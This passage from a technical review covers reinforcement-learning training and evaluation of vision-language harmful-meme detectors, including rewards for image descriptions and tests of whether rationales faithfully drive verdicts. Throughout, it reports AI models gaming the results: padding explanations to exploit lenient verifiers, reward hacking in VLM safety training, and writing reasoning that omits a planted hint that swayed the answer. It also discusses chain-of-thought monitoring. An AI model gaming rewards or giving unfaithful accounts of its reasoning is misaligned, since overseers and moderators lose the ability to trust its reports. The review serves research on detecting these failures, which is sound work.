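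$$r_{visual} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the second answer is right,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward improved average accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points across three models, compared with rewarding the answer alone. It had less effect on how often a model gave a right answer after an inadequate description. The paper reports that the average rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the three-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the seven-billion-parameter one. But the seven benchmark figures printed beside these averages give a fall from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller model and no change from 8.7% for the larger one.

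A describer can also give the reader the answer. *Seeing with You* (2026) sets the reward to zero if another language model finds that the description gives away the answer. A harm detector would have a strong incentive to do this, because a single sentence such as "this picture promotes crime" tells the reader whether the image is harmful.

A model can also exploit this kind of reward by citing irrelevant details. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wrote access rules for software agents as programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, so they could calculate exactly which features determined each decision. When they rewarded a model for citing enough features to settle the decision, it learned to cite nearly all of them, in one case eight when three would have been enough. Its reward reached 0.94, while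 an exact score that also penalised irrelevant features fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.87.

No published harm detector seems to have been trained with a reward for descriptions that suffice without the image. *SAFE-MEME* (2024) prompts a model to classify a meme from its caption and a description of the image, but the description earns no reward. Vision-SR1's training data cover mathematics, science and general images, while CapRL++ uses natural scenes, charts, documents and short videos.

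A direct adaptation would give a language model the caption "look like a million bucks" and the detector's description of the picture, then have it choose between "harmful" and "benign". But a description that invents a masked man would make the right answer easier to reach. An accurate description might also fail if the language model doesn't connect a printer and banknotes with counterfeiting.

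MuPHI's pairs could reduce the first problem. Both items in a pair share a picture, so the detector could describe the picture without seeing the caption, and the language model could then judge that description with each caption. If the detector invented a criminal, this might help with the harmful caption but would make the benign one look suspicious. Asking about plain facts, such as "How many people are in the picture?", would catch the invention more directly.

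### Object, reading and policy

A rationale for a harmful item needs at least three separate checks: whether the objects it describes are in the image, whether its interpretation of the combination is right, and whether the policy it applies covers that interpretation.

| Check | For the printer item | Automatic check | Annotation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A printer and two 100-dollar bills are visible | Detection and segmentation models; text recognition for captions | Boxes or short factual answers on a sample, to measure the models' errors |
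| Reading | The picture makes the idiom refer to counterfeit cash | None that is independent of a model's judgement | The correct reading of each item, ideally with tempting wrong ones |
| Policy | The platform forbids making counterfeiting look attractive | Matching the named rule to a label; a program, if the rules and facts are in a fixed format | The rule that applies to each item, updated when the policy changes |

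The object check is the easiest to automate, but it covers less than a description does. Finding a printer and banknotes doesn't establish that the banknotes are coming out of the printer rather than lying next to it. Asking a VLM a specific question would probably be a better way to check that relation than using two bounding boxes.

Even a perfect object check doesn't test whether the model understood how the image and caption combine. In a MuPHI pair, the printer and banknotes are in the same place whether the caption is harmful or benign, so a reward for boxes is the same for both. The "financial empowerment" rationale also passes. DGM4 is different because the detector has to find the altered face, whereas the printer image is unaltered and no region of it contains the harm. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in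 which, for 34% of errors on image-text pairs, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own.

To check the reading, somebody has to write down what each item means. MuPHI's 330 corrected rationales do this for about a fifth of its items. HarmTrace's annotations also help, but they record whom a meme attacks and where, and don't fully explain how. Developers could turn each written reading into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a rationale interprets the item as promoting counterfeiting, encouraging financial success or advertising a printer. A language model could answer that from the rationale without judging the image. It could still make mistakes, but choosing among three stated readings is easier than deciding what a meme means. Annotators would have to include misreadings that detectors actually make among the choices, or the question would be too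 easy.

The policy check is separate because a correct reading doesn't determine the verdict. If a platform's rules forbid only instructions for making counterfeit money, a joke that glamorises counterfeiting might be allowed. BLM-Guard can reward a rationale for naming the right type of violation because its advertisements are labelled by type. If an item is labelled only "harmful", the label can't be used to detect a rationale that cites the wrong rule.

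Policies also change, and a checker that uses an old version rewards outdated decisions. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much changing a policy can affect decisions by deleting one rule at a time. Deleting the most important rule changed the decision for 10.1% of the 124,416 possible requests, and deleting the least important one changed 2.3%. Their rules are programs with fixed inputs, so they could count every case. But a rule such as "do not promote illegal activity" needs interpretation, and nobody can list all the memes it covers.

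### What a wrong check teaches

A checker can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and training can reinforce either error. Suppose an object detector recognises banknotes reliably but misses printers when a caption covers part of them. All eight rollouts for the printer item call it harmful. Four point to the banknotes and the printer, and get a location score of 0.5. The other four point only to the banknotes and get 1. If their other scores are equal, GRPO gives the complete rationales an advantage of −1 and the incomplete ones +1. The model being trained learns to leave out the printer, even though the image wouldn't show counterfeiting without it.

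Consistent errors like this are more dangerous than random ones. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, random errors in reading the model's citations weakened the training signal, while checkers that were consistently too generous led the model to pad its explanations. An average error rate can hide this difference, so developers should also look at which claims a checker gets wrong. For memes, they could test it on drawings, small objects and pictures partly covered by text.

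A crude check of visual evidence can increase reward hacking. Yao and colleagues trained VLMs to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. When they trained their two-billion-parameter model with a reward based on reference answers, a much larger VLM classified 25.5% of its responses to clear-cut items as reward hacking. Adding a keyword-based check of the visual evidence and a penalty for hallucinations raised this to 27.7%, and the rate on ambiguous items from 30.6% to 36.7%. Using a VLM to judge whether the evidence matched the image reduced hacking on questions about charts, but the same VLM was also the judge in the evaluation, so this result may be too favourable.

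Penalising only the words that the check rejects could limit the damage when the check is wrong. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes Perceval, which lowers the advantage only of tokens that it identifies as part of a hallucination. If it wrongly rejects the printer, it doesn't lower the advantage of the sentence about the banknotes. The paper reports that the hallucination rate fell at first and then levelled off, and interprets this as a sign that the model wasn't learning to get hallucinations past the checker. But the rate could also level off because the model has learned to avoid only the mistakes that Perceval catches.

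## When the stated reasoning is not what decides the verdict

A rationale can identify the printer and the banknotes, explain the caption correctly and cite the right rule without having affected the verdict. Checking it against the image, a gold text or a policy would not reveal this, because those checks only examine what the rationale contains. To test faithfulness, researchers change the input, change the rationale or tell the model not to reason, and see whether the answer changes. They developed these tests mostly for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, but they would also work on a harm detector.

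### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that they added text to a question to favour one answer. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their written reasoning never mentioned the added text.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied this method to models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The test has four steps:

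1. The model answers an exam question, for example with A.
2. The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to D.
4. A second model reads the reasoning for those questions and decides whether it states that the professor's opinion affected the answer. Merely repeating the opinion doesn't count.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no such training in reasoning. Reasoning models from Qwen and Google reached 47% and 68%, and no model without reasoning training exceeded 13%. The rates also depended heavily on the type of hint. When the hint was a black square next to one option, the three reasoning models acknowledged it in 17% to 35% of cases. When the user objected to an answer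 and asked "Are you sure?", the reasoning almost never gave the objection as the cause of the switch.

Rewarding correct answers may therefore make reasoning more open about hints, but these models differ in more than their rewards. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from almost 0% to 48% on the professor hint after supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tracked faithfulness during training with an outcome reward. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), faithfulness rose at first and then levelled off, so more of the same training would not have made the reasoning reliably faithful.

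For a harm detector, the hint could be a note that an experienced moderator marked the printer item as benign. If the verdict switches to "benign" and the rationale talks only about "financial empowerment", the rationale has left out something that affected the verdict. But the test needs a correction when there are only two labels. Chua and Evans found that 1% to 5% of answers change for unrelated reasons, such as small differences in wording. With four options, some of those changes are to an answer the hint didn't favour and aren't counted, but with two labels, every change from "harmful" is to "benign". If 10% of verdicts switch after the hint and 4% would have switched anyway, about four in ten of the "unfaithful" rationales may be right not to mention the moderator.

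A hint test also checks only whether a detector's stated reasoning mentions the planted hints. The reasoning could mention every hint and still omit another influence on the verdict, such as the detector treating banknotes as a sign of harm.

### Is an omission a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers conclude too much from hint tests. Any explanation in words leaves out most of what happens inside a model, so a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. With three small language models, they confirmed that at least 80% of rationales failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then sampled many answers to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other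 two. With hints that marked an answer less openly, taking more samples hardly raised this chance.

This supports the idea that some models can mention the hint, but it does little to help a moderator, who reads only one rationale. If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time, but the one the moderator reads will omit it 87% of the time.

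Their other argument concerns cause and effect. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the rationale that the model writes without the hint and $c_h$ the one that it writes with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint has a direct effect and an indirect one:

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

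The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old rationale. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the rationale that the model wrote after seeing it. The invented figures below show both effects for the printer item, where the hint is a note that favours "benign".

| Note in the input | Rationale | Probability of "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the note | 10% |
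| Yes | Written without the note | 30% |
| No | Written with the note | 50% |

Here the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40, so the note works mostly by changing the rationale. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models with the professor hint, even though the rationales didn't mention it. (Their automatic judge recognised only 31% of the mentions that people found, but the results from their alternative tests also held for rationales that contained none of the hint's words.)

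So a rationale can influence the verdict and still omit the reason the model adopted that rationale. In the example, the "financial empowerment" argument pushes the detector towards "benign", but a moderator reading it would want to know that the detector made the argument only because somebody else had already called the item harmless.

### Cutting off, corrupting or replacing the rationale

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning while keeping the question the same. They tested a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer is the same with no reasoning, it was probably fixed before the model wrote anything. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of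 the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The written steps clearly affected its answer. The two tests ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order, and larger models mostly relied less on their reasoning.

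Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, go further and plant a whole argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning. They call the model faithful on a problem if three conditions hold:

- Without the planted argument, the reasoning and the answer agree.
- With it, they also agree, or the text explains why the model changed its mind.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

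Twelve open reasoning models failed on 49.7% of the problems tested. In the most common type of failure, the text after the planted argument was incoherent. For example, a model would continue the flawed argument and then give its original answer without explaining the change.

The third condition would be an odd requirement for a harm detector. If the researchers plant the "financial empowerment" argument, and the detector objects that printing money is a crime and keeps its verdict of "harmful", it does what a moderator would want but fails by this definition because its conclusion didn't change. Han and colleagues found that a lack of influence caused fewer failures than incoherence, so this problem accounts for only part of the 49.7%.

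The results also depend on which part of the reasoning researchers corrupt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of the reasoning disturbed answers less than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied. In a rationale about the printer, changing the last sentence to "so this is benign" would probably reverse the verdict, but that would show only that the detector copies stated verdicts. Changing "the bills are coming out of the printer" to "the bills are lying next to the printer" would better test whether the evidence affects the verdict.

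A detector that always writes a rationale may behave strangely without one, so its verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the rationale's argument. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that most of the effect of disturbing a model's reasoning came from disrupting its format, not its content. Researchers can control for this by replacing the rationale with filler, such as a row of dots. If dots change the verdict on 12 of 96 items and a contrary rationale changes it on 15, most of the effect does not come from the argument.

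An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous, because the detector may have ignored the rationale, or it may have detected the mistake and relied on the image. A VLM can attend to the image again after a corrupted sentence, so it has more ways to recover than a text-only model.

### Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning

The easiest test is to compare the model's scores with and without reasoning before it answers. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%. It added only one percentage point on a set of logic questions, although the tests above showed that the model relied on its reasoning more there than on any other task except algebra. On a sentence-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%.

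These results are compatible because accuracy reflects only the net change in correct verdicts. If reasoning corrects ten wrong verdicts in 100 and makes ten right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though reasoning changed 20 verdicts. This comparison can therefore show whether reasoning improves accuracy enough to justify using it, but not whether the model's verdicts depend on it. To investigate that, researchers would have to compare the verdicts item by item, and even then a changed verdict wouldn't prove that the stated reason caused the change.

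Reasoning doesn't always help VLMs. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks about where objects are in real scenes. Before further training, the model averaged 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. After supervised training and GRPO, it averaged 65.2% with reasoning, only one point above the original model's direct answers.

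### Reasoning and answer drift apart under GRPO

Kancheti and colleagues trained a model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, rewarding format and correct answers. Its score rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of answers that contradicted the reasoning also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one example, the reasoning supported "lamp", but the model answered "box", which was correct. A VLM judge also found that more than a quarter of the statements about the image were wrong.

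*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller change in the same direction. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated as inconsistent with the reasoning. In the last column, the reward also included a consistency check. Kancheti and colleagues' reward checked statements against the image as well.

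| Test | Supervised only | GRPO | GRPO with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven spatial benchmarks | 7.4% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 14.8% | 18.7% | 12.5% |
| MMVU (video) | 17.7% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher rate of inconsistency on videos of everyday activities, where the model has to choose the next action. After GRPO, only 57.9% of the model's answers were consistent with its reasoning. Text-only language models show a related decline in Han and colleagues' test. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the share of faithful cases from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

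The likely cause is that an outcome reward depends only on the answer, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage. If the reasoning favours "lamp" but the model gives the right answer, "box", training makes both the reasoning and the answer more likely. GRPO also makes sound reasoning less likely when it ends in a wrong answer, which can be the more common case. In Video-R1, a model that others had trained with GRPO, Huang and colleagues found sound reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases on MMVU and flawed reasoning with a right answer in 2.5%.

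Open contradictions between rationale and verdict seem to be rarer in meme detectors. In ExPO-HM's human evaluation, annotators found that the verdict followed from the rationale in 96% of answers from plain GRPO. With only two labels, it is usually clear which one a rationale supports, so this agreement is easy to achieve and only weak evidence that the stated reasoning decided the verdict.

Ordinary accuracy counts a correct verdict even when the reasoning contradicts it. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) therefore subtracts correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support. A detector that is right on 90 of 100 items, but whose reasoning doesn't support 12 of those correct verdicts, would score 78.

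### Training for consistency

Adding consistency to the reward has worked well on its own terms. Kancheti and colleagues set minimum levels for three scores: whether the answer follows from the reasoning, whether statements about the image are true, and whether boxes around objects are in the right place. They normalise each score separately within a group of rollouts and add up the resulting advantages:

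$$A = A_{task} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k, \qquad \lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k).$$

Here $\bar{c}_k$ is the average score in the current batch and $\tau_k$ is the required minimum. The weight $\lambda_k$ starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 5. If 75% of the correct answers in a batch are consistent and the minimum is 95%, the weight for consistency rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. Once consistency exceeds 95%, the weight falls. The judge scores consistency only when the answer is right, so a model can't earn credit with a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

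This method reduced contradictions to 1.7% and raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.2%. GPT-5.4, which had no part in training, rated 86.0% of the statements about the image as true, up from 72.7%. Adding the consistency and box scores into a single reward also reduced contradictions, to 4.2%, but accuracy fell slightly, to 65.0%. The consistency judge only compares the written reasoning with the answer, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the answer.

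Huang and colleagues build an intervention into the reward. After the model reasons and answers a multiple-choice question, they shuffle the options, keep the reasoning and have the model answer again. The model earns the largest bonus if both answers are correct. On MMVU, the model trained with this reward chose the same option both times on 74.6% of questions, compared with 49.8% for a model trained with plain GRPO from the same supervised starting point.

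A model can fail the shuffling test even when it follows its reasoning faithfully. Reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "so the answer is C", and a model that follows this text will choose C even after another option has moved there. Huang and colleagues attribute the supervised model's score of 31.4% to such phrases. A harm detector that answers with 1 or 0 could fail in the same way if researchers swapped the meanings of the two numbers, so they would first have to remove the stated verdict from the rationale.

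*Why2Speak* describes an attempt to directly reward a model for how much its decisions depended on its reasoning. After training, the model was no more faithful than the base model or one trained only for accuracy, and even the measure that the reward targeted hadn't improved in the final tests. One explanation is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Results also varied more between runs with the same reward than between different rewards, so a single successful run would have been weak evidence that a reward worked.

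### When the text crowds out the image

A long rationale may weaken a VLM's use of the image. The evidence comes mostly from attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each earlier word or part of the image when it produces the next word. *Don't Blink* (2026) explains that the model encodes the image once while the text keeps growing, so a fixed amount of visual information shares the model's attention with more and more words.

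*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that reasoning VLMs hallucinated more on general visual benchmarks than comparable models not trained to reason. They also paid less attention to the image, and their attention to it fell further as their reasoning grew longer. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) found that attention to the image dropped sharply at points where the model was unsure how to continue, and that the model then wrote an invented passage. In a rationale about the printer, such a point might come right after "the combination suggests", where the next word could be "success" or "counterfeiting".

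Rechecking in words does not necessarily help. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tested models on questions about images after removing the visual information needed to answer them. The models wrote more passages that questioned or rechecked their work, but they still rarely declined to answer.

*Don't Blink* adds a warning for rewards like ExPO-HM's, which favour certainty. A model can become more certain while using the image less, because the text it has already generated makes one answer much more likely, and low entropy wouldn't reveal that the model was using the image less.

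GRPO may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues found that their GRPO model attended to the relevant parts of a video more thoroughly than the supervised model did, even though its reasoning often contradicted its answers. The supervised model was more likely to describe events that hadn't happened, such as a ball being hit from a tee. Meme rationales are also short. ExPO-HM's answers averaged 52 tokens after its training on categories, so there is much less text to draw attention away from the image than in a long mathematical argument. Attention weights are also an indirect measure, since a model can attend to the banknotes and still misread what they mean.

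### No direct test on a meme detector

Nobody seems to have published a hint test, or a test that corrupts the rationale, for a VLM trained with reinforcement learning to detect harmful memes. The closest result is in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, where a text guard's verdicts almost never changed when it regenerated its reasoning. The reasoning may have had no influence, or each new version may have supported the same verdict.

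Work on moderation often assumes that a model's written reasoning influences its verdict. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), for instance, presents written reasoning as a way for a system to explain its decision and so support human moderators. The paper also cites better accuracy with reasoning, but that doesn't show that the stated rationale is the real reason for a particular verdict.

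No experiment yet shows whether GRPO made the rationales more or less important to the verdicts, but running one would take few resources. A team could compare CHIL or ExPO-HM with the same detector before GRPO, measuring how often each changes its verdict when the team replaces its rationale with dots, corrupts a detail in it or substitutes a contrary reading.

### Should training reward the reasoning?

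Researchers disagree about whether to reward the text of the reasoning. The argument for rewarding it is that an outcome reward barely constrains it. Contradictions in Kancheti and colleagues' model more than tripled under such a reward, and the reasoning in Meta's experiments sometimes shrank to almost nothing.

The case against grading a model's reasoning is that the grader has only the text and can't observe how the model reached its answer, so it rewards reasoning that looks good. Chua and Evans tested this with pairs of responses that gave the same answer after a hint, where only one response acknowledged the hint. They had GPT-4o rate each response for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding draws, GPT-4o rated the response that didn't acknowledge the hint higher in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model had written the pair. A reward based only on the answer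 would have been the same for both responses. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the graders that companies use, and a grader instructed to reward openness might choose differently.

Companies that monitor their models by reading their reasoning have a particular reason to leave that reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than checking only its actions and outputs, but that changes in training could destroy this advantage. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI training runs in which the graders were accidentally given the chain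 of thought. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side, partly because the studies measure different things. Reasoning models acknowledge hints more often than ordinary ones, which suggests that outcome rewards do little harm. But Han and colleagues found that the same kind of training made reasoning and answers less coherent after a planted argument. A model could easily become more likely to acknowledge hints and less consistent at the same time.

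Moderation differs from monitoring because the rationale is part of the product. A model's reasoning can be messy if users see only the answer. But a moderator needs a short, accurate explanation that cites the relevant rule, and an outcome reward does not reward the detector for writing one. For this purpose, training has to shape the text to some extent, even if that makes it a less reliable record of how the detector decided.

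One compromise is for the detector to reason privately, give its verdict and then write a separate explanation. Only the explanation would earn a reward for its text. Kmainasi and colleagues' detector already has this structure, although their follow-up also rewarded the length of the private reasoning. Plain GRPO would undermine the separation because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. In a group where every verdict is right, that advantage would depend on the explanation's score, so training would favour whatever private reasoning came before a high-scoring explanation.

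Developers could avoid this by calculating separate advantages, as Yeh and colleagues do for EFR. The private reasoning and the verdict would get an advantage based on the label, and the explanation would get one based on its own score. The separation would still be incomplete, because the same network produces both parts, and what it learns for one could affect the other. No one seems to have published a test of this arrangement in a harm detector.

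An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so it is faithful only if it reports what did influence the verdict. A reward for accuracy can conflict with this. Suppose a picture shows a printer and bills, but the private reasoning wrongly includes a masked man, and the verdict "harmful" depends on him. A faithful explanation would mention the man, but a check against the image would penalise it for doing so. Training would then favour an explanation that mentions only the printer and the bills, which would hide the mistake from the moderator. To prevent this, developers could also check the private reasoning against the image, without using the result as a reward, and send the item to a person whenever the reasoning relies on something that isn't in the picture.

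## Testing a trained detector

A detector can score well on its usual test set and still ignore the picture, rely on the tone of the caption or misinterpret the item in its rationales. To look for these failures, an evaluator can first hide either the picture or the caption, then change one of the two, then test the detector on unfamiliar datasets, and finally compare its rationales with ones people have checked. The order matters because a detector that needs only the caption can also do well on some of the later tests.

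### Hiding the picture or the words

If a detector does as well with the caption alone as with the whole item, its score is not evidence that it reads the caption and image together. Saha and colleagues ran this control on two untrained models in the first version of their paper. In the text-only runs, the models received only the words extracted from each meme. For the image-only runs, the researchers used text-recognition software to find the words, then covered them with filled rectangles larger than the detected text boxes. The scores are macro-F1.

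| Model | Input | MuPHI | FHM | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 55.5 | 56.4 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
| | Image only | 46.9 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 48.6 |
| | Both | 47.6 | 53.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text only | 67.7 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| | Image only | 42.5 | 48.0 | 59.9 | 55.5 |
| | Both | 49.1 | 48.3 | 34.0 | 32.8 |

Both models scored higher on every dataset with the words alone than with the whole meme. On MuPHI, Qwen2.5-VL got 59 of 96 items right from the words alone and 52 from the words and picture together. In five of the eight comparisons, the picture alone also gave a higher score than the whole meme. Some of the low scores probably reflect a bias towards one label. For example, LLaVA's 32.8 on Harm-P is close to what a detector would score by giving every meme the same label.

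Saha and colleagues conclude that neither half is enough for a good score, so the datasets must contain many items that require both. LLaVA's result on MuPHI complicates this. MuPHI's captions are meant to be harmless on their own, so they should reveal nothing about the label, yet LLaVA got 67.7% of items right (65 of 96) from the captions alone, without any training. Coin tosses would do that well less than once in 1,000 attempts. The uplifting tone of the benign captions probably explains the result.

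An evaluator should train a second copy of the detector on the captions alone, with the same items and labels. Hiding the picture from the finished detector is a weaker control, since that detector may do badly only because it has never seen captions without pictures. If the text-only copy scores 80 and the full detector scores 90, the picture can account for only ten points of the full detector's score.

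Earlier meme classifiers relied heavily on words. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers trained on hateful text did about as well on unfamiliar meme datasets as classifiers trained on memes. They estimated that text contributed 83% to the meme classifiers' decisions on average. Adding automatic image descriptions reduced the text's share to 52%, but F1 also fell by 0.02, so making a classifier rely more on the image doesn't necessarily improve its performance.

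### Changing one half of an item

A counterfactual pair is two items with opposite labels that differ only in the image or only in the text. FHM contains both kinds, and its creators kept the changes minimal, according to *Read as You See* (2025). In MuPHI, only the caption changes.

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the detector gives two different verdicts. The correct flip rate is the share for which both verdicts are right. Suppose a detector judges ten pairs:

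| Verdicts | Pairs | Flip | Correct flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| "Harmful" for both items | 3 | No | No |
| "Benign" for both items | 1 | No | No |
| Both wrong | 1 | Yes | No |

The flip rate is 60% and the correct flip rate is 50%. The detector gets 14 of the 20 items right, so its accuracy is 70%. If $c$ is the correct flip rate, $w$ the share of pairs with both verdicts wrong and $a$ the accuracy, then

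$$a = c + \frac{1 - c - w}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c - w = 2a - 1.$$

An accuracy of 70% is therefore compatible with any correct flip rate from 40% to 70%. Scoring pairs gives information that accuracy doesn't, but the flip rate is hard to interpret alone, because even a detector that guesses at random has a flip rate of 50% and a correct flip rate of 25%.

Saha and colleagues report that untrained VLMs respond only weakly to these changes. The first version of their paper gives untrained Qwen2.5-VL an accuracy of 54% on MuPHI's test items. If it had that accuracy on complete pairs, then out of every 100 pairs, it would get both verdicts right in only about eight more pairs than it would get both wrong.

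In the current version, CHIL raises the correct flip rate by up to 3.8 and 5.4 percentage points over label-only training. The evaluation used 457 MuPHI pairs and 1,050 FHM pairs, so a 3.8-point improvement is about 17 MuPHI pairs or 40 FHM pairs. These are the best results, so a typical improvement is smaller.

Most of the 457 MuPHI pairs must include an item from outside the held-out test set. That set has 96 items, enough for at most 48 separate pairs, so at least 409 pairs can't come entirely from it. The paper describes all of them as test pairs, but its reported rates differ by as little as 0.2 points, which is the change one pair makes in a set of 457. In a set of 48, one pair would change the rate by 2.1 points.

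The way the researchers split the dataset also separates pairs. They drew the test items at random within each category, without keeping the two members of a pair together. The first version counts only four complete MuPHI pairs in its test set. This is about what chance would produce. If each of the 48 harmful test items had one partner among the 623 benign items, and 48 of those were in the test set, one would expect

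$$48 \times \frac{48}{623} = 3.7$$

complete pairs. Many test items therefore probably have a partner in the training or validation data.

This overlap could raise or lower the scores. A detector that has memorised the printer picture as harmful will misjudge the same picture with a benign caption, so training on one member of a pair can make the other harder to judge. But if both were in the training data, the detector may have memorised both labels, and correct answers on both are then weak evidence of how it would judge a new pair. Developers can prevent the overlap by keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split, along with any near-copies, such as MuPHI's two harmful items with banknotes coming out of a printer.

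Another problem is that the first version's scores on pairs may be ordinary accuracy over single items, although the paper states that a pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are right. It reports 87.5% for label-only training and 100% for MuPHIRM on the four MuPHI pairs, and 62.2% and 68.5% on 78 FHM pairs. No whole number of pairs out of four gives 87.5%, and neither does an average over three runs, but seven right items out of eight does. If the scores are ordinary accuracy, the correct flip rate for label-only training on the FHM pairs could be as low as 24%.

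An evaluator also needs the FHM pairs that put the same words over different pictures, because MuPHI's pairs can't reveal whether a detector relies only on the caption. Aggarwal and colleagues' classifiers scored 0.18 higher in F1 on "text confounders" than on "image confounders", as one would expect if they were more sensitive to a change of words than to a change of picture.

A detector can pass both kinds of pair without connecting the picture with the caption. For example, it could give one point for a suspicious picture and one for a suspicious caption, and answer "harmful" at two points. It would flag the printer with "look like a million bucks", and correctly clear both the printer with a benign caption and the wallet with the original caption.

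Swapping captions between harmful items could expose this shortcut. An evaluator could put "look like a million bucks" over the nuclear cooling towers and "unleash the energy" over the printer. Both the image and the caption would come from harmful items, so the detector would probably flag each combination, although neither means much. People would have to label the new items, because some would happen to be harmful.

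### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

In a transfer test, the researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on the others. The first version of the paper compares MuPHIRM with label-only training in all 12 train-test pairings of the four datasets. MuPHIRM scored higher in ten of them, and its average gain was 8.6 points of macro-F1.

The largest gains came from training on Harm-C, with scores rising from the label-only detector's 33.3 to 61.2 on FHM and from its 32.8 to 58.2 on Harm-P. A detector that gives every item in a balanced test set the same label scores exactly 33.3, averaging an F1 of 0.667 for that label and 0 for the other. On Harm-P, it would score 32.8 if that label were right for 48.8% of the memes. The label-only detector had therefore almost certainly stopped distinguishing between the classes on both datasets, although it scored 82.8 on Harm-C itself.

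Such a collapse is a real failure that a platform would want to know about, but it has a large effect on the average. The two gains add up to 53.3 points, more than half of the 103.2-point total over all 12 combinations. The other ten average 5.0 points.

A collapsed detector's scores may still distinguish harmful items from benign ones. If it gives hateful memes a 30% probability of being harmful and harmless ones 10%, it answers "benign" every time with a 50% threshold, but a 20% threshold would separate them perfectly. Evaluators could check for this by reporting how often the detector answers "harmful" and the area under its ROC curve. This area is the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random benign one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

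The current version tests three detectors and reports a smaller advantage. When the training set was MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, CHIL scored 2.5 points higher on average than label-only training and improved 81% of the results. That percentage matches 22 of 27 combinations, since each detector was trained separately on three datasets and tested on three others each time. The average gain is about as large as the variation between training runs that the paper reports for its verifier ablation, although an average over 27 results is more reliable than any one of them.

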